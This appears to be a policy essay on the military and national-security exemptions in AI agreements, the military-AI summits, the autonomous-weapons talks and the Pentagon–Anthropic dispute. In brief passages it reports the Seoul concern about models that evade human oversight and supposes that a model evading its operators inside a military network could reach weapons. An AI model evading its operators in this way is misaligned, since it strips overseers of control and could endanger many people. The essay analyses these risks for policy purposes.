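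Binding rules can also be delayed after they are adopted. The AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose among job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. These duties are separate from those for the most advanced models, so the delay did not remove the legal basis for the code of practice. Similarly, the Amendment to the nuclear Convention took almost eleven years to come into force.

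The US federal government has gone back to pledges, this time with deadlines. In September 2026, leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, they pledged in it to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

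The accord goes further than California's law on outside review, although it is voluntary. All six companies, counting xAI as part of SpaceX, had already published safety frameworks, so the accord does not cover the Seoul signatories that had not published one. The auditors are due a month before the standards. They could use that month to learn how the companies work, but they will have no agreed way to judge whether a company's controls are good enough until the standards arrive.

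## Military and national-security exemptions in AI agreements

AI companies' safety pledges concern the models they build and release, not what an army or intelligence agency later does with them. Governments have mostly kept that subject out of their own AI agreements too, either by excluding military use explicitly or by never mentioning it. If they changed their minds, they could discuss military AI at the next summit without amending anything they have signed, but a body whose mandate excludes the subject would need a new mandate.

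### What the summit declarations leave out

The Bletchley Declaration does not mention armed forces. Britain had narrowed the subject before the summit by how it described the danger. The UK government's guide to the meeting, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), names two risks: misuse, as when a "bad actor" gets help from AI with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. On misuse, the aim was to stop "non-state actors". Nuclear security is by definition limited to the same actors, and officials in both fields treated governments as responsible for preventing harm rather than as a possible threat.

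The guide left other harms, such as bias and misinformation, to existing international processes, including the Council of Europe's. It did not mention the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the obvious place to send military questions.

Darren Jones, a British Labour MP, had predicted the omission in August 2023. In UKTN's *UK summit is first step on long road to global AI safety* (2023), he wrote that China ought to attend and that the military aspect would be off the agenda if it did. He also saw little hope of global agreement on military AI, since the UN talks had stalled, at times because of Britain. China did attend. Jones did not organise the summit, so his column does not show why the organisers left the subject out, but his reasoning resembles that of the 2014 nuclear summit's fact sheet, which described military stocks as too sensitive to discuss.

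According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, the severe risks that ministers from 27 countries and the EU described in Seoul included models that evade human oversight and models that help non-state actors develop chemical or biological weapons. MLex (2024) reports that China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement. The Seoul texts have no military exclusion, but they do not deal with military use either.

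The Paris statement comes closest to addressing military AI. Its signatories called for a global reflection on AI that would cover, among many other topics, respect for humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict. During the summit, France also launched a separate declaration on human control over AI-enabled weapons, and about two dozen countries, most of them European, joined it.

The declaration from the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi does not mention military AI either. Governments promised to work together "while respecting national sovereignty" and recognised the importance of security in AI systems. Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Iran all endorsed the declaration, and they would have had trouble agreeing on a text about military AI.

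### Explicit exclusions at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly has excluded military AI more explicitly. In March 2024 it adopted a US-sponsored resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that covers only systems in the non-military domain. A Chinese-sponsored resolution that July, on helping poorer countries develop AI skills, has the same restriction. Both countries wanted their armed forces left out, though they disagreed about much else in AI policy.

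The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) also limits the activities of two bodies, created in August 2025, to "the non-military domain". One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI every year. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies and others.

Diplomats widened this exclusion as they revised the text. The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) stated only that the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement behind the two bodies, concerned non-military AI. The third revision added that the resolution did not cover the "development or use" of AI for military purposes. A panel member could still have argued that this limited the resolution and not the panel's research. The fourth revision, in July 2025, ruled out that argument by naming the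 activities of the panel and the dialogue in the exclusion. The UN General Assembly adopted this wording without a vote.

Military AI still came up at the first dialogue, despite the exclusion. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons when he opened the meeting in Geneva that July. But none of the four agenda themes was military, and the governments had no mandate to act on his call.

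The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, limits its scope by type of technology rather than type of user. Its experts, led by Yoshua Bengio, study general-purpose AI. This excludes targeting software built for a missile but includes a general-purpose model that an army adopts. However, the experts depend on published evidence, and armed forces publish little about how they use such models.

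### Binding law has the same exemption

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, exempts AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies regardless of who uses the system, so it also covers a private contractor working for an army.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If an army and a police force share a surveillance system, the Act covers it, because police work is not an exempt purpose. According to the Act's preamble, a system built for the military comes under the Act once somebody uses it for civilian or humanitarian work, and a civilian system is exempt when an army uses it, even without modifying it.

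The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3 of the treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, excludes matters of national defence without conditions. The exemption for national security is weaker. A government need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, but the parties understand that such activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions.

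| Agreement | Legally binding? | Military and national-security uses |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | No | No exclusion, no mention |
| Seoul texts, 2024 | No | No exclusion; the weapons risks they name involve non-state actors |
| Paris statement, 2025 | No | No exclusion; one reference to humanitarian law |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | No | No exclusion, no mention |
| UN resolutions of March and July 2024 | No | Military uses excluded |
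| UN panel and dialogue, 2025 | No | Military uses excluded, including from their activities |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Yes | Both excluded where the purpose is exclusively military, defence or national security |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Yes, for states that ratify it | Defence excluded; governments may exempt national security |

Making AI rules binding would therefore not be enough to extend them to armies. The amended nuclear Convention, for example, is binding but excludes military material. The non-binding summit declarations are the only texts in the table without a military exclusion, probably because they demand so little that no defence ministry needed one.

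### The summits on military AI

Governments have discussed military AI in separate forums. The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in February 2023, Seoul in September 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Each ended with a non-binding text.

| Text | Countries endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
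| Call to Action, The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, 2026 | 45 | No | No |

The first two totals come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), an analysis by RSIS, a Singapore research institute. The third depends on the date of the count. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* gives 35 signatories out of 85 countries present, RSIS counted 40 three weeks later, and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45. Three of the 45, Britain, France and Pakistan, have nuclear weapons.

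The subject was only one reason for the poor result in A Coruña. In a Reuters report that Dawn published as *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), delegates said uncertainty about US-European relations had made some countries hesitate to sign anything jointly. RSIS adds that organisers had planned the summit for 2025 and that interest faded during the delay.

In the A Coruña text, governments affirmed that international law applies to military AI and that humans remain responsible throughout a system's life. They left out three of the five main recommendations of an international commission set up by the REAIM process, including a binding agreement to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. RSIS finds this unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. But the text is weaker on this point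 than the earlier Seoul blueprint, which included a non-binding sentence on keeping humans in control of such decisions.

In February 2023 the US State Department published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which asked for human control over nuclear decisions. The final version, published that November, dropped this request. It asks states to review AI weapons for legality, test them throughout their life, put senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. Nearly sixty countries had endorsed the declaration by late 2024, though not China or Russia.

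In November 2024 the presidents of the two largest military powers, Biden and Xi, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, describes this in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) as a sign of "shared interest in hard safety boundaries despite their rivalry". The statement was a sentence in the accounts of a meeting, and it did not define control or provide a way to check compliance. A year later the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution about the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. According to RSIS, every nuclear-armed state, including the United States and China, voted against it or abstained.

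The UN General Assembly also passed resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025, both sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea. The first, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI systems. The second called for three days of informal discussion in Geneva in June 2026.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

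The oldest of these forums deals with weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. It is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. States have discussed autonomous weapons there since 2014, and the treaty's review conference in November 2026 was their chance to start negotiating rules.

Most states at the conference wanted to negotiate a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the week. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed a one-year negotiation, and a less ambitious proposal set 2028 as the deadline. But the conference works by consensus, so any party can block a decision.

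In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the text was cut back. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but his account gives the wording at each stage. By Thursday evening, delegates had put every operative part of the 2028 proposal in square brackets, which show that somebody objects, and "consider and formulate" had been added as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday afternoon, the proposal was for a "framework protocol", which would mainly restate existing law and which few delegates could explain. By two o'clock on Saturday morning, states were considering whether to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument", without having decided whether it would be binding. Russia still objected. Ninety minutes later, the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer referred to prohibitions and restrictions.

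The conference adopted that version, with 2028 as the target date. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a "significant achievement" but admitted that others might see the glass as half empty, according to Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. Løvold describes both countries weakening the text earlier in the week, but the final objections he describes, on the last night, are Russia's. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, also attributes the collapse to Russia.

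Løvold thinks that states serious about a treaty must now pursue it elsewhere. Governments that wanted to ban landmines in the 1990s, and cluster munitions a decade later, did this by negotiating treaties outside the same convention. Both treaties have more than a hundred parties, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither.

### Exempting a use instead of a stock

The nuclear exemption applies to specific material. A kilogram of plutonium stored for weapons cannot be in a civilian reactor at the same time, so experts can estimate how much of the world's stock is military.

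Nobody could calculate a military share of AI in that way, because a hospital, a bank and an air force can all run copies of the same model at the same time. The exemption applies to what the air force does with its copy. Russia needed an act of parliament to withdraw from its plutonium agreement with the United States, whereas a civilian model can become exempt under European law as soon as an air force starts using it.

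Suppose a company in the EU sells one AI model to three customers. A hospital uses it to prioritize emergency patients, the police use it to judge how reliable evidence is, and the army uses it to rank targets. The AI Act classifies the first two uses as high-risk and will require accuracy and human oversight once those rules take effect. The army's use is exempt, although the model is the same and its mistakes could kill people. If the police later borrow the army's version, the Act applies to their use of it.

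AI safety testing has an advantage over the nuclear arrangement when civilian and military customers use the same model. A test done before the company sells the model to anybody also gives the army some information about its own copy, whereas better guards at a university reactor do nothing to protect a warhead store. But an exempt customer can also change its copy, for instance by training it further on secret data or removing the filters that make it refuse certain requests, and then the army is no longer using the model that was tested.

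Someone who steals an AI model from a defence network gets the same capabilities as someone who steals it from the company, much as stolen plutonium is dangerous whether it comes from a military or a civilian site. Armed forces may guard their networks better than companies do, but people also assumed that military uranium was better guarded before three activists reached the storage building at Y-12.

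### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

If public rules exempt military use, the developer's contract may be the only outside limit on how an army uses an AI model. Anthropic sought contractual assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work. The Next Web gives this account in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

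Courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

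During the dispute, President Trump set out the government's policy in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June. It directs defence and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced commercial models quickly and from several suppliers. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable a model the military depends on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against this policy, but can grant exceptions of up to a year. An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations links the clause on suppliers directly to the Anthropic dispute, according to a summary from Fudan University in Shanghai.

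The government has a serious argument that soldiers who rely on a model in combat would be in danger if the supplier could switch it off, whether out of principle or because a foreign power had got into its systems. Letting a company decide which missions are acceptable would also move a public decision from an elected president to company directors whom voters cannot remove. The memorandum also states that commanders remain responsible for what AI does under their authority, and it forbids unlawful surveillance.

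Anthropic also has reasons for its position. A developer may know better than a general where its model fails, and an autonomous weapon acts before anyone can correct an error. The ban on unlawful surveillance protects people only as far as the law does, and legislators wrote most surveillance law before machines could read and summarise millions of people's messages. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American civil-liberties group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

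Even if Anthropic had won the assurances, they would have been a weak substitute for public rules. They would have covered only one company's models, and the memorandum tells agencies to use several suppliers to avoid depending on any one. A military that dislikes one company's terms can buy from a competitor with looser ones. The public also has no say in terms that a company and a ministry negotiate in private.

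### Does the exemption remove the gravest uses from scrutiny?

Critics of the exemption object that the agreements on AI cover software that screens job applicants but leave out some of the most dangerous possible uses of AI, such as choosing whom to kill, spying on a population and managing nuclear weapons. Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, said after the Geneva conference that states had agreed to keep talking "while these weapons enable atrocities".

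Armies and intelligence agencies exempt from AI agreements are still bound by other laws. Humanitarian law forbids attacks on civilians whatever software picks the target, and constitutions and courts still constrain intelligence agencies. The exemption removes the duties specific to AI law, such as testing for accuracy, keeping records and explaining a decision to the person affected. Outsiders would learn through those duties that a system was breaking the older laws. If an army attacks an ambulance because its model mistook it for a troop carrier, the attack may be unlawful, but no AI agreement obliges the army to disclose that its model makes such mistakes.

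Militaries also have their own rules. A US national security memorandum on AI ordered that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons be updated within 90 days. The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks this could radically change the American approach (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). Agencies must also develop shared methods for testing AI and ensure they can monitor and correct the systems they use. Some of these rules may be strict, but a president can cancel a predecessor's orders. The memorandum rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject and its guidance, which had barred agencies from taking humans out of decisions on using nuclear weapons. Part of the replacement is in a classified annex, so the public cannot tell whether it contains a similar ban.

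The critics could strengthen their case by pointing out that governments at Bletchley worried about losing control of advanced AI systems. That danger does not depend on whether a company or an army operates the system, and a model that evades its operators inside a military network might have access to weapons. Governments at the nuclear summits could at least claim that they had started with the material thieves were most likely to steal. Those at the AI summits have no similar reason to think that losing control is less likely, or would do less harm, in military hands.

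### Would the major powers have stayed away?

Defenders of the exemption reply that an agreement covering military AI would lose the countries that matter most. Events in February 2026 seem to support them. Governments endorsed the A Coruña text on military AI and the New Delhi declaration, which does not mention military AI, within two weeks of each other. The United States, China, Russia, India and Israel, all of which have nuclear weapons, endorsed only the New Delhi declaration. At least 39 of the 45 countries that endorsed the A Coruña text also endorsed the New Delhi declaration, so most supporters of rules for military AI were willing to endorse a declaration that omitted the subject.

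The comparison is less clear than it looks, because the New Delhi declaration contains almost no demands. The United States and China might also have declined to endorse a text that required governments to inspect their companies' models, even if it did not mention military use.

Earlier summits suggest that the United States and China do not reject agreements merely because they cover military AI. Both countries endorsed the first REAIM text in 2023, and the United States endorsed the second. The United States then refused to sign the Paris statement of 2025, which imposed no limits on military AI. Its position seems to have depended more on which administration was in office, and how that administration viewed international agreements in general, than on whether a text mentioned armed forces. China did not sign in A Coruña, but Geopolitechs reports that its delegate there promised to strengthen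 exchanges on governing military AI.

Russia and the United States have also taken part in the autonomous weapons talks for more than a decade. They are willing to discuss military AI but resist binding rules on it. A treaty that includes the major powers therefore probably needs the exemption, at least for now. A summit that only exchanges views and issues voluntary statements needs it less. The organisers of the AI summits could have tried a modest agenda item on military use, such as how governments test the models they adopt, and there is little evidence that anyone would have walked out.

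A summit host might still have chosen not to take the risk. Britain wanted China at Bletchley and could have decided that a non-binding paragraph was not worth even a small chance of China staying away.

### Can rules on models reach the military copies?

Lawmakers can keep the exemption and still affect what armies use by regulating a model before anyone decides what it is for. European law already does this in part. The AI Act distinguishes general-purpose models from the systems that people build on them. The exemption in Article 2(3) covers systems, while the duties to assess and reduce a model's most serious risks fall on the company that puts the model on the European market, and they still apply if the company also sells the model to an army.

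American policy makes this route more useful. The memorandum directs agencies to adapt commercial or open-source models where they can, and to close the gap between what the public can use and what national-security staff have. Many military systems will therefore start from models that companies have also tested for civilian customers. If a law made those tests stricter, the military would benefit without accepting any duty itself.

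The method works less well the more the military version differs from the civilian original. Agencies may customise a model or build their own when a commercial one does not suit them, and a model that a government builds in secret and never sells has no civilian version for a regulator to examine. Tests on the original also cannot answer questions about how agencies use the model, such as how many seconds an officer gets to approve a target or whose messages the model reads.

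After release, a company that finds a dangerous flaw can correct its public service the same day, or withdraw it. Under the memorandum, however, it needs government approval before making a material change to the military's copy. This requirement exists because an unexpected update could break something that soldiers depend on. But while officials decide, the military would be using a version that the company no longer considers safe enough for the public.

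Security agencies are gaining a larger role in checking civilian models. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the federal government up to 30 days' access to the most capable models before release. Tanner and colleagues explain that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency lead this work, while the civilian standards institute is only consulted. No AI agreement gives outsiders similar access to the versions the agencies adapt for their own use, although Congress and the agencies' own inspectors can ask about them.
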